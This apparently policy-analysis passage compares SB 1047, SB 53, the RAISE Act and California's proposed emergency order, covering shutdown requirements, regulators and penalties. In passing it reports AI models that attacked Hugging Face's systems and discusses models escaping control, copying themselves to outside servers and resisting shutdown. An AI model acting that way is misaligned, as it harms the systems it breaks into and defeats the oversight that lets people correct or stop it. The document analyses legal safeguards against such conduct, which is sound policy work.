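SB 1047, in AGORA's copy, defined a "full shutdown" as the end of operation of all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model that the developer controls
- every covered model derivative that the developer controls

SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown covered derivatives, including unmodified copies, so switching off one server would not have been enough if the same model was still running for customers on another. But the definition only required the model to stop operating. The bill had no rule on restarting, so the developer could have kept the weights in storage and restarted the model the next day.

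SB 1047 would have required a developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before beginning initial training. During training, that may take little more than a tested procedure for halting the job on every machine. It is harder once a model is in wide use, because the company has to know where each copy runs and be able to cut it off. The bill did not define "promptly", but the annual auditor would have had to check that the capability existed.

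The $10 million minimum for fine-tuned derivatives also left a gap in the shutdown requirement. Under a literal reading, a company that spent $2 million fine-tuning its model to answer legal questions could have left that version running during a "full" shutdown. A court would probably have resisted that reading because it defeated the rule's purpose.

### Who could have given the order

SB 1047 required developers to describe in detail, in their safety and security protocols, the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. The bill did not list any conditions, so one developer could have promised a shutdown if the model copied itself to an outside server, and another only if the model had injured someone.

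Those promises would have had some legal force, because the developer had to implement its protocol as written. A developer that promised to shut a model down after an escape but kept it running would have broken the law. Weak shutdown conditions would also have counted against a developer when a court judged whether it had taken reasonable care. The bill's separate ban on using or releasing unreasonably risky models could have forced a developer to withdraw one, regardless of its protocol.

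The Attorney General would have had to sue and persuade a judge to order a shutdown. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, lists a court-ordered full shutdown and deletion of the model and its weights among the remedies, both available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill mentioned neither remedy, but it allowed injunctions and any other relief the court considered appropriate, so a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown.

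### Customers of large computing clusters

Many developers rent the machines they train on. SB 1047 therefore put separate duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator needed written procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, contact details and source of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
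- repeat these checks before each use, if the customer regularly used that much computing
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request
- promptly shut down any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models

Banks have similar "know your customer" rules. The records could have helped the state find developers that ignored the bill, and the operator could have stopped a model if its developer could not or would not. But the bill did not specify when an operator had to halt a customer's work, and it gave operators no protection from customers who sued over a mistaken shutdown.

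The June draft covered only resources used to train a covered model, while the final bill also covered resources used to operate models. The change was of limited help because the duties still applied only to customers using enough computing power for a full training run, and running a finished model takes far less. A thief who rented a few machines to run a stolen model would probably not have triggered any checks.

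The bill also set no period for counting a customer's use. A customer renting a tenth of a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second could perform at most 10^19 per second. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 116 days, and the customer would be about 6% of the way there after a week. The bill referred to "prospective" customers, which suggests that operators had to make the checks at the start, based on the customer's planned use.

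### A model on the developer's servers

A company that offers its model only through its own website controls the model even if it rents the servers, so it would have needed a way to cut off every user at once.

It is less clear whether a developer controls a copy of its model when a cloud company also sells access to it under its own contracts. SB 1047 did not define control. A developer that could withdraw the model from the cloud company at any time would probably have controlled that copy. If the developer had to give 90 days' notice, the state could have argued that the developer controlled the copy but could not shut it down promptly. Developers would have had to settle this in their contracts with cloud companies.

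A shutdown also depends on monitoring, because the developer must first notice the problem. OpenAI, for example, realised that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had stopped them. SB 1047 required monitoring only indirectly, through the protocol and the duty of care.

### Weights on other people's machines

A developer that publishes a model's weights does not control the copies other people download. Under SB 1047, the developer could have carried out a full shutdown by stopping only its own copies, even if the downloaded copies kept running.

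The same is true of stolen weights and of a model that copies itself to an outside server. The word "full" was misleading, because a shutdown would not have reached the copies that are hardest to stop. Better drafting could not have fixed this, since someone who holds the weights can run them on their own machines and remove any remote switch from the software. SB 1047 relied instead on preventing the loss of control, by requiring cybersecurity protections before training and reasonable care before release.

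### A model that runs an electricity grid

A utility might use a developer's hosted model to balance supply and demand on a regional grid. If the developer discovers that attackers are using the same model to break into hospital computer systems, stopping every copy could cause a blackout, but leaving them all running could lead to deaths.

SB 1047 required the developer to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not exempt the grid or specify which danger should take priority. A shutdown that left the utility's copy running would not have been full. But unless its protocol promised an immediate full shutdown, the developer could have cut off everyone else first and given the utility an hour to switch to manual control. A careful developer would have planned that sequence with the utility in advance.

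If the utility ran a copy of the model on its own servers, the developer would probably not have controlled that copy. The utility would then have decided whether to shut it down, and it had no shutdown duty under the bill.

### Whether the rule would have ended open release

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and could be liable for later uses they did not control, which would discourage them from releasing open models.

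The first part of this objection had some basis in the version of the bill that the Chamber was criticising. That version defined a full shutdown to include copies held by the developer or by anyone operating a computing cluster, according to the text reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It could have covered a stranger's downloaded copy on a large cloud service. An exception applied to models released under some standard licences, but the Chamber called it "unnecessarily difficult to interpret".

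The committee rewrote the definition so that developers could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, rather than in the model itself. It also excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. In its analysis, the committee assured open-source developers that the models they download would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The new definition did not fully support that assurance, because it still included covered models outside the developer's control. The final bill excluded those as well.

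That answers the complaint about shutdown but not the one about liability. SB 1047's duty of care covered derivatives, including copies that other people held. A developer cannot recall published weights if it later discovers a danger, so a court might have expected it to test more thoroughly before releasing them. The bill could therefore have discouraged open release of the riskiest models, even though the shutdown rule did not prohibit it. Extra caution before release seems justified for a model that might help someone kill thousands of people.

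### What SB 53 and the RAISE texts have instead

Neither SB 53, as the California Legislature published it, nor either text of the RAISE Act requires developers to be able to shut down their models. They also don't require operators of computing clusters to identify their customers or to be able to halt those customers' work.

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require a developer's frontier AI framework to cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which is the required subject closest to shutdown. A company could include a shutdown plan there, and would then have to follow it, but it could also promise only to investigate. Because the laws define these incidents narrowly, the response plan need not cover the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been hurt. The framework must also cover safeguards based on risk assessments and the risk that a model used internally will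 get around oversight. Shutdown would fit under either subject, but the company decides whether to include it.

The June 2025 RAISE text required developers to test whether a model could evade the control of its developer or user. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists this testing, but not shutdown, among the contents of the safety and security protocol, though it presents the protocol as part of the final law. The Attorney General could have argued that an AI agent with access to bank accounts needed an off switch as one of its "appropriate safeguards", but the developer could have proposed a different safeguard.

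### New York reconsiders

Hochul said the state could investigate safeguards such as a kill switch when she introduced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Infobae describes the mechanisms under consideration as ways to isolate or turn off an advanced model that is out of control.

It was not settled whether AI companies or the government would hold the switch, according to Edwards (2026) in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*. Giving it to companies would resemble SB 1047, while giving it to the government would go further than any of the California or New York texts. Edwards calls the announcement a "significant about-face" because Hochul had insisted on weakening the RAISE Act a year earlier. Asked whether she regretted those changes, Hochul did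 not answer directly but said the state could strengthen the law in the next legislative session, according to World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*.

Senator Gounardes already had a bill in committee that would have the state set minimum standards for safety frameworks, and officials could choose to include a shutdown requirement in those standards. On the day of Hochul's announcement, Clark (2026) also reported a new bill to build on the RAISE Act in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act*. Despite the headline, Clark lists the bill separately from Hochul's remark about kill switches. By early December, New York had not adopted a shutdown requirement.

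### California's proposed emergency order

In September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study of a kill switch for AI models. His order did not require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, recommended that companies prepare verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and that the state have power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

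According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could issue the order only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate what happened.

| | SB 1047 | California's November 2026 proposal |
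|---|---|---|
| Could the developer have to prove it can shut down? | Yes, in an annual audit | Yes, in regular independent tests |
| Who decides first? | The developer | The developer |
| Who can overrule it? | A court | State officials, in an emergency |
| When does a court become involved? | Before the state can force a shutdown | After the order takes effect, if the developer challenges it |

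The main advantage over SB 1047 is speed, since a dangerous model could do a lot of harm while lawyers prepare a case. But officials would have to judge technical evidence within hours, and a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model. The least-restrictive rule reduces that risk. For example, officials might disconnect a model's agents from the internet while people kept using it as a chatbot.

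CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as meant for cases where a company refuses to act. Officials can act only on a danger they know about, so a shutdown power would need the broader incident reporting that the agency also recommends, with a 48-hour deadline for most serious incidents.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the agency acknowledges that disabling models already running on independent servers is hard. The agency wants outside testers to check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself elsewhere, and it wants developers to plan with cloud companies. These steps could prevent some escapes, but they would not recall weights a developer had already published.

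The proposal needs legislation. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed a narrower rule that would require developers to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" an AI system. Developers could then, for example, slow a model that runs a power grid before deciding whether to stop it.

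## The bodies that receive reports, make rules and enforce

SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General most of the work of receiving information, writing rules, investigating and suing. It would also have created a nine-member board to approve new rules. SB 53 divides a smaller set of duties among three existing offices. The final RAISE Act creates a specialist office, DIGIT, which can write rules and charge developers for its costs. Neither enacted law lets any office order a developer to strengthen a weak safety plan.

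| Function | SB 1047 | June 2025 RAISE text | SB 53 | Final RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives reports | Attorney General | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Cal OES; Attorney General for employees' warnings | DIGIT |
| Writes rules | Government Operations Agency, with the board's approval | Nobody | Cal OES, on one narrow subject | DIGIT |
| Investigates | Attorney General, with a right to see full safety plans and audit reports | Attorney General, with a right to see nearly full safety plans | Attorney General, under general powers | Attorney General, under general powers; DIGIT can send questions |
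| Sues or fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT over registration and fees only |

Investigation is the least developed of the four functions. None of the texts lets an official enter a laboratory or run a model. Attorneys general can usually demand documents under other state laws when they suspect a violation, so the lack of inspection powers matters most before anyone suspects a specific violation.

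### The Board of Frontier Models

SB 1047 placed the board inside California's Government Operations Agency and made it independent of the Department of Technology. In AGORA's copy, its nine members were:

- five people appointed by the governor and confirmed by the Senate: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
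- two academics with expertise in AI, appointed by the Speaker of the Assembly
- two people appointed by the Senate Rules Committee, for whom the bill set no qualifications

Board members had to be free of outside influence, could not take instructions from anyone, and could not have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. The industry member would therefore probably have come from a company too small to train a covered model, or would have had to leave a larger company and sell any shares in it.

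The rules on removal undercut the board's independence. Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could dismiss them at any time. The governor chose the board's executive officer and five of its nine members, so a governor who disliked a proposed rule could have replaced a majority of the board, subject to Senate confirmation.

Each year the Government Operations Agency was to update the compute thresholds, issue binding rules for auditors and publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks. The board had to approve all three before they took effect, but it could not write rules itself. Developers had to consider the guidance but did not have to follow it.

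Under SB 1047, developers would have sent their confidential incident reports, compliance statements and full safety plans to the Attorney General. The bill did not require the Attorney General to share them with the agency or the board, so the people writing the rules might have known less about the industry's failures than the lawyers enforcing them.

### Cal OES and the Department of Technology

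Under SB 53, Cal OES receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from laboratories' internal use of their models. The agency coordinates California's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and houses the state's cybersecurity centre. That experience prepares it to handle emergencies, but not necessarily to judge whether a laboratory's tests are any good.

The published text of SB 53 gives Cal OES one rulemaking power. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident reporting rules if the federal standard is about as strict or stricter. A developer that chooses this route complies with the state's reporting rules by following the federal standard, and violates SB 53 if it fails to do so.

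Like Cal OES, DIGIT can recognise a federal standard, but New York requires a developer that follows the standard to send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to federal authorities. SB 53 has no such requirement, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports if it recognises a federal standard.

SB 53 does not empower Cal OES to clarify the law's ambiguous terms, so the office can't adopt a regulation that explains when a model's deception counts as an incident. When a Cal OES deputy director told legislators that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, he was giving the office's opinion, which does not bind the Attorney General or a court.

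The Department of Technology's only role under SB 53 is to advise on who the law should cover. That role does not include recommending minimum safeguards or a better definition of an incident. The department does not automatically receive incident reports, although Cal OES may share them with appropriate state agencies.

### DIGIT's place in New York's government

The final RAISE Act assigns its work to an unnamed office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Hochul named the office DIGIT in January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026), she proposed it as the "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", which would also cover social media, chatbots and pricing algorithms. Its staff may therefore have to divide their attention between frontier models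 and these other subjects.

The law firm Jones Walker points to the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, which may make developers take DIGIT's letters seriously. But that reputation comes from regulating financial companies that the department licenses. It sets minimum cybersecurity safeguards for them and can threaten their licences. The RAISE Act gives it no comparable power over AI developers.

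DIGIT also lacks the formal independence that SB 1047 would have given its board. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints. The act sets no rules on the qualifications or financial interests of the office's staff, although New York's general ethics laws apply.

DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, became deputy director in September 2026. Spangler describes him as a technology lawyer who formerly led compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake and teaches the subject at Fordham University. His background suits an office that must first get companies to file documents correctly. The office will also need people who can judge whether a model's tests are sound.

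### Registration and fees

The Department of Financial Services has told large frontier developers to register through its new portal by 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The duty to register begins when the act takes effect, so a developer that waits until December does not break the law.

The rule resembles a licensing requirement because, under the New York State Senate's text, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. But the act does not let DIGIT reject a complete and truthful statement on the grounds that the developer's safety plan is poor.

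If a company does not register, gives false information or does not pay, DIGIT can impose civil penalties after notice and a hearing. The Paypers, a news site on the payments industry, reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The wording may also cause trouble, because the penalty applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term the act does not define. A court would probably read it as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

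The Department of Financial Services must divide the cost of administering the act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares". The act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, an article on the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua, puts the state budget for implementing the act at $10.4 million, to pay for computer systems and staff. If eight developers divided that sum equally, each would pay $1.3 million, or 0.26% of the revenue of a company that had just passed the $500 million threshold.

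A regulator funded by the companies it supervises can become reluctant to offend them. The risk is smaller for the New York office than for a paid auditor, because a developer cannot withhold its fee or switch to a more lenient office. But a developer can stop operating in New York, and the remaining developers would then have to pay its share.

### What DIGIT can put into a rule

DIGIT may adopt rules "to implement" the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Its rulemaking power takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the rest of the new article, so the instructions developers received in 2026 are guidance rather than rules.

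DIGIT's clearest use of this power would be to interpret the act. For example, it could state that a test of hacking ability is not an evaluation "designed to elicit" deception, which would remove one of the main doubts about whether a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would be reportable.

Alston & Bird describes the department as responsible for setting safety standards for frontier models. That goes further than the act, which mentions implementation, reporting and publication. If the department required every developer to run a particular biological test, it would invite a lawsuit. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state agency's restrictions on smoking because the agency had made policy choices that belonged to the legislature. A developer could make a similar argument, and could add that when the legislature rewrote the act, it removed a duty to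 implement appropriate safeguards.

A disclosure rule would be easier to defend. DIGIT could require developers to explain why they chose each danger threshold and which stronger tests they rejected. A company could still choose a weak test if it justified the choice in writing.

### The Attorneys General

Under all four texts, an Attorney General brings the main lawsuits. Under SB 53, "only" the Attorney General may sue for the civil penalty, and the final RAISE Act states that it creates no right for private parties to sue over violations. If either state's Attorney General has other priorities, nobody else can enforce the frameworks under these acts.

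DIGIT enforces only the New York law's provisions on registration and fees, though summaries of the law can make its role sound broader. These are the "certain provisions" that the law firm Davis Polk correctly says the office will enforce. If a developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public or hides an incident, the Attorney General decides whether to sue. She does not need a referral from DIGIT, and DIGIT cannot make her act on one. Voters elect New York's Attorney General separately from the governor, so the two offices may disagree about which companies to pursue.

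On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET). The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, draft policy proposals and provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). James's *Here’s What My Office Did This Week* (2026) also lists data privacy, digital scams and online safety among the unit's concerns.

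The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) says the New York attorney general's ASSET unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI. The article reported in late November that the office was still looking for lawyers for the unit, so it may begin enforcing the RAISE Act before it is fully staffed.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but James's office had already invited AI workers in September to report dangerous or potentially illegal activity through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists other laws on which she could base a case, including New York's data security statute and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking. These laws could matter if an AI agent breaks into a computer system without injuring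 anyone, because the RAISE Act may not require such an intrusion to be reported.

General laws may also allow injunctions, a remedy that the enacted frontier laws lack. SB 1047 expressly let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction. The sections of SB 53 and the final RAISE Act that enforce developers' safety duties mention only civil penalties. New York's Executive Law lets the Attorney General seek an injunction against a business that repeatedly breaks the law, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows one against unlawful business practices. In both states, the Attorney General would still need a violation to stop, and choosing weak safeguards does not violate either act.

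### The research centre at Binghamton

On 10 November 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that it brings together about 80 researchers to test AI systems for safety and security, with Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University as interim directors. The centre could supply much of the technical knowledge that a small office of lawyers and compliance staff would lack.

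CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* quotes Morrisett on one of the center's research problems, how to use "formal methods to prevent agents from escaping their sandboxes". Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as its designers specified. Such research could help developers build safer test environments and help DIGIT recognise implausible descriptions of companies' test environments.

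The centre has $55 million in backing, The Paypers reports, and will help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. Its researchers will use computers belonging to Empire AI, which Diario Libre says has about $340 million in public money and $160 million in private investment. But the RAISE Act does not mention the centre or give it any right to see a developer's models. If the centre finds a framework dangerously weak, that finding is expert advice with no legal effect of its own.

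### A framework that an official thinks is dangerously weak

Suppose the developer that tests for biological dangers with a multiple-choice quiz publishes its plan in January. The plan covers every required subject, describes the quiz accurately and sets the danger threshold at a score of 95%. An official reads it and concludes that the model could help someone make a pathogen at a much lower score.

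Under SB 1047, the official would have worked for the Attorney General, who could have asked for the full protocol and sued immediately, because a weak protocol was itself a violation. The state could not have obtained a fine unless there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but it could have asked a judge to stop the developer from training or releasing the model until the developer improved the protocol. The Government Operations Agency could only have described better tests in its next annual guidance, which would have addressed the whole industry.

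The June 2025 RAISE text also let the Attorney General demand the plan, challenge its protections as unreasonable and seek an injunction. No agency would have issued guidance, so the court would have had to rely on expert witnesses and on what other developers did.

Under SB 53, nobody officially receives the framework. An official at Cal OES who reads it on the company's website can alert the Attorney General but has no power to demand a better test. The Attorney General can check whether the framework is complete and truthful. This framework is both, so the state has no case under SB 53 and can only try to persuade the company or ask the legislature to change the law.

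DIGIT has more options, though none of them stops the release:

1. It can send questions to the company's registered contact. The act makes that person responsible for receiving inquiries but does not expressly require an answer. If the company does answer, a misleading reply about catastrophic risk could break the law.
2. It can ask the Binghamton centre to assess the quiz and publish criticism of it, since the framework is already public.
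3. It can refer the framework to the Attorney General, who could sue if it lacked the required detail. A precise description of a bad test probably has enough.
4. It can propose a rule requiring all large developers to justify their tests and thresholds. That would take months and would not directly make the quiz any harder.
5. It can recommend minimum safeguards to the legislature in its first annual report, due in January 2028.

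Publishing criticism may be the most effective of these in the short term, because customers and investors could react before the state finished writing a rule. It would work less well against a company with loyal customers or one that used the model only internally.

### A specialist regulator or a recipient of reports

One argument for a specialist office is that it can do routine work that nobody in California has to do. DIGIT will have a list of registered developers and can notice when one misses a quarterly summary. Cal OES has no register, so it is harder to tell whether a company that files nothing has nothing to report or is ignoring the law. An office that reads several developers' reports can also spot a recurring failure that each company regards as a one-off.

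New York also funds its oversight by charging the developers it supervises. SB 53 charges developers no fees and provides no funding for Cal OES's new work, so the office must rely on the state budget and may have to choose between spending on AI and spending on wildfires. New York's fees do not guarantee that it can hire experts, because AI laboratories can pay engineers far more than a state salary, but the Binghamton centre lets the state draw on specialists who already work at universities.

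Supporters of the California model can reply that giving the body that receives reports limited powers costs less and makes the law more predictable. A developer can read its duties in the statute without wondering what an office will add next year. Unpredictability is a greater concern when several states write their own rules. A White House official told Spangler that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". But if DIGIT mainly requires more disclosure, a developer can often satisfy both California and New York with one longer document.

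Another objection is that a regulator's silence can look like approval. If DIGIT and the Binghamton researchers review a framework and raise no concerns, the developer may cite that review when victims sue it for negligence. The review would not excuse carelessness, but it might influence a jury. An office that only collects reports gives companies less of this protection.

California's suit against OpenAI in November also shows that a determined Attorney General can act without a specialist regulator. But that case followed a public breach by the company's models, and a weak framework or a dangerous internal test may never attract as much attention. To find those problems early, an office needs to read technical documents regularly and have the power to demand the evidence behind them. DIGIT can start reading the documents in January 2027. The legislature could give it a clear right to see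 test records and require developers to answer its questions, while leaving the choice of safeguards to the companies.

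## How large the penalties are

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the final RAISE Act allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE text would have allowed fines of tens of millions of dollars, though under SB 1047 only for violations that caused harm or put the public in imminent danger. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $900 million for a company with $30 billion in revenue.

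### The formulas and their conditions

| Text | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for later violations | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 10% of the model's training compute cost | 30% of that cost | Harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety |
| June 2025 RAISE text | $10 million | $30 million | None beyond the violation |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | The violator is a large frontier developer |
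| Final RAISE Act | $1 million | $3 million | The violator is a large frontier developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | Intent or negligence |

In AGORA's copy of SB 1047, the fine depended on what the computing used to train the model would have cost at average cloud prices. The violation had to cause death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety, but none of these had to amount to a critical harm. If a developer skipped a required safeguard and its model then destroyed one shop's sales records, the state could have asked for up to 10% of that computing cost. The bill may also have covered a developer whose poor security let thieves steal its own weights, because it did not say whose property had to be stolen.

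SB 1047 covered a model trained from scratch only if the computing cost more than $100 million, so its maximum fines for such a model would have been more than $10 million and $30 million. The June 2025 RAISE text used the same two figures as fixed amounts. New York's first draft had tied the fine to compute cost, so the match is probably deliberate.

The June 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act left out the harm condition. The Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million from a developer that deployed a model without a safety and security protocol, even if the model caused no harm. The amount had to reflect the severity of the violation.

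In SB 53, as the California Legislature published it, the penalty clause covers four failures by a large frontier developer:

- not publishing or sending a document the law requires, or producing one that does not comply
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement
- not reporting a critical safety incident
- not following its own frontier AI framework

The fine under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation, and the law does not adjust the $1 million limit for inflation. An earlier draft set the limit at $10 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the cut among the concessions to the bill's opponents. In his veto message on SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025) reports that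 the experts he then appointed focused more on transparency and reducing risk than on punishing companies.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 toward developers that never publish a safety plan. It lets the state seek up to $1 million immediately, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed a fine only after the omission caused harm or imminent danger.

The final RAISE Act penalises the same four failures as SB 53, but the Future of Privacy Forum lists the Act's $3 million limit for repeat violations among the main differences between the two laws. The RAISE Act also has a separate penalty for large developers that do not register. Under the New York State Senate's text, DIGIT can charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it, which would come to $365,000 over a full year.

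For unpaid fees, DIGIT can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". That could mean the original debt alone, or an equal penalty on top of it. The Attorney General might also seek the $1 million fine for a missing disclosure statement, because the act requires that document and says DIGIT's sanctions are additional to other penalties.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the EU's formula. The 3% limit exceeds the €15 million limit when turnover is above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives it misleading information, ignores a measure it has requested or refuses it access to a model for evaluation. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and the fine must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

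### Duties without a fine

The penalty clauses of SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply only to large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers face no fine for breaking the duties that apply to both groups.

The gap affects incident reports most. Customers can see that a transparency report is missing, but a smaller developer that hides an injury caused by its model may never be caught. SB 53's findings mention avoiding burdens on smaller companies "behind the frontier", but a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations is not obviously behind it.

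Both acts leave other laws in place, which narrows the gap. California's Attorney General could treat a smaller developer's violation as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law and seek an injunction and up to $2,500 per violation. The developer might argue that legislators deliberately exempted it from penalties, although SB 53 says the duties it imposes do not limit existing remedies.

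Even large developers have a few duties that the penalty clauses omit. Both acts require a developer to keep the full text of a redacted document for five years and to review its framework annually, but neither lists failing to do these things as a punishable violation. A developer that skips the review risks a fine only if its framework promises a review, or if the framework becomes outdated and no longer complies.

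### Injunctions, damages and employees' lawsuits

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have sought an injunction, monetary damages, punitive damages and legal costs in addition to a fine. Under the general rule in California's Civil Code, punitive damages would have required clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The bill did not specify whose losses the damages would cover, but damages after an attack that killed 300 people could have been many times the fine.

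SB 1047 would also have made it harder for developers to escape these payments. It would have voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. Courts would have had to hold related companies jointly liable, as far as the law allowed, if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would have prevented the state from recovering money. Operators of large computing clusters would have faced their own fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations, even if no harm resulted.

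The June 2025 RAISE text, in AGORA's copy, allowed injunctions but did not mention damages. The two enacted laws give the Attorneys General neither.

Employees have stronger remedies under SB 53 than the state does. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If a court orders temporary relief for the employee, the order stays in force while the company appeals.

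### A $200 million model and two developers

Suppose two companies each spend $200 million on computing to train a model. The first has audited revenue of $30 billion. The second, the laboratory described earlier, has raised $3 billion but has annual revenue of only $20 million. The table shows the highest fine for each company, in dollars and as a share of its annual revenue, assuming the violation also meets SB 1047's condition about harm.

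| Text | $30 billion company, first violation | $30 billion company, later violation | $20 million laboratory, first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $20 million (0.07%) | $60 million (0.2%) | $20 million (100%) |
| June 2025 RAISE text | $10 million (0.03%) | $30 million (0.1%) | $10 million (50%) |
| SB 53 | $1 million (0.003%) | $1 million (0.003%) | None |
| Final RAISE Act | $1 million (0.003%) | $3 million (0.01%) | None |
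| EU AI Act | $900 million (3%) | $900 million (3%) | €15 million (most of a year's revenue) |

The larger company takes in $1 million of revenue in about 18 minutes. SB 1047's $60 million is less than a day of its revenue, and the EU maximum is about 11 days' worth. For a company just above the $500 million threshold in the enacted laws, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, which is about 60 times the share it is for the larger company.

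The enacted laws do not expose the laboratory to a fine. SB 1047 would have exposed it to one as large as its annual revenue, although it could have paid with its investors' money.

SB 1047's maximum fines would have risen with the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If that cost was $1 billion, the developer could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Compute cost has little to do with how much harm a violation causes or how much the company gains from it. A developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have faced a smaller maximum fine.

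### Turnover and run rate

AI companies often publicise their run rate, a projection of annual revenue that is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The EU fine depends instead on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a company's monthly revenue rises in equal steps from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December, its turnover for the year is $30 billion, but its December run rate is $48 billion. Applying the 3% to the run rate would give $1.44 billion instead of $900 million.

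The difference between run rate and annual revenue can also affect whether a company faces any fine in California or New York, because the $500 million threshold is based on gross revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer with a run rate of $700 million in December may have earned only $400 million that year, so it would not be a large frontier developer the next January.

If a developer belongs to a larger group, the EU maximum also depends on whose turnover counts. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets the limit as 3% of the whole group's turnover. If an AI subsidiary earns €1 billion and its group earns €200 billion, this reading raises the maximum from €30 million to €6 billion. The Act's article on these fines refers only to the turnover of the "providers", so a company could contest the higher figure.

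### Counting violations

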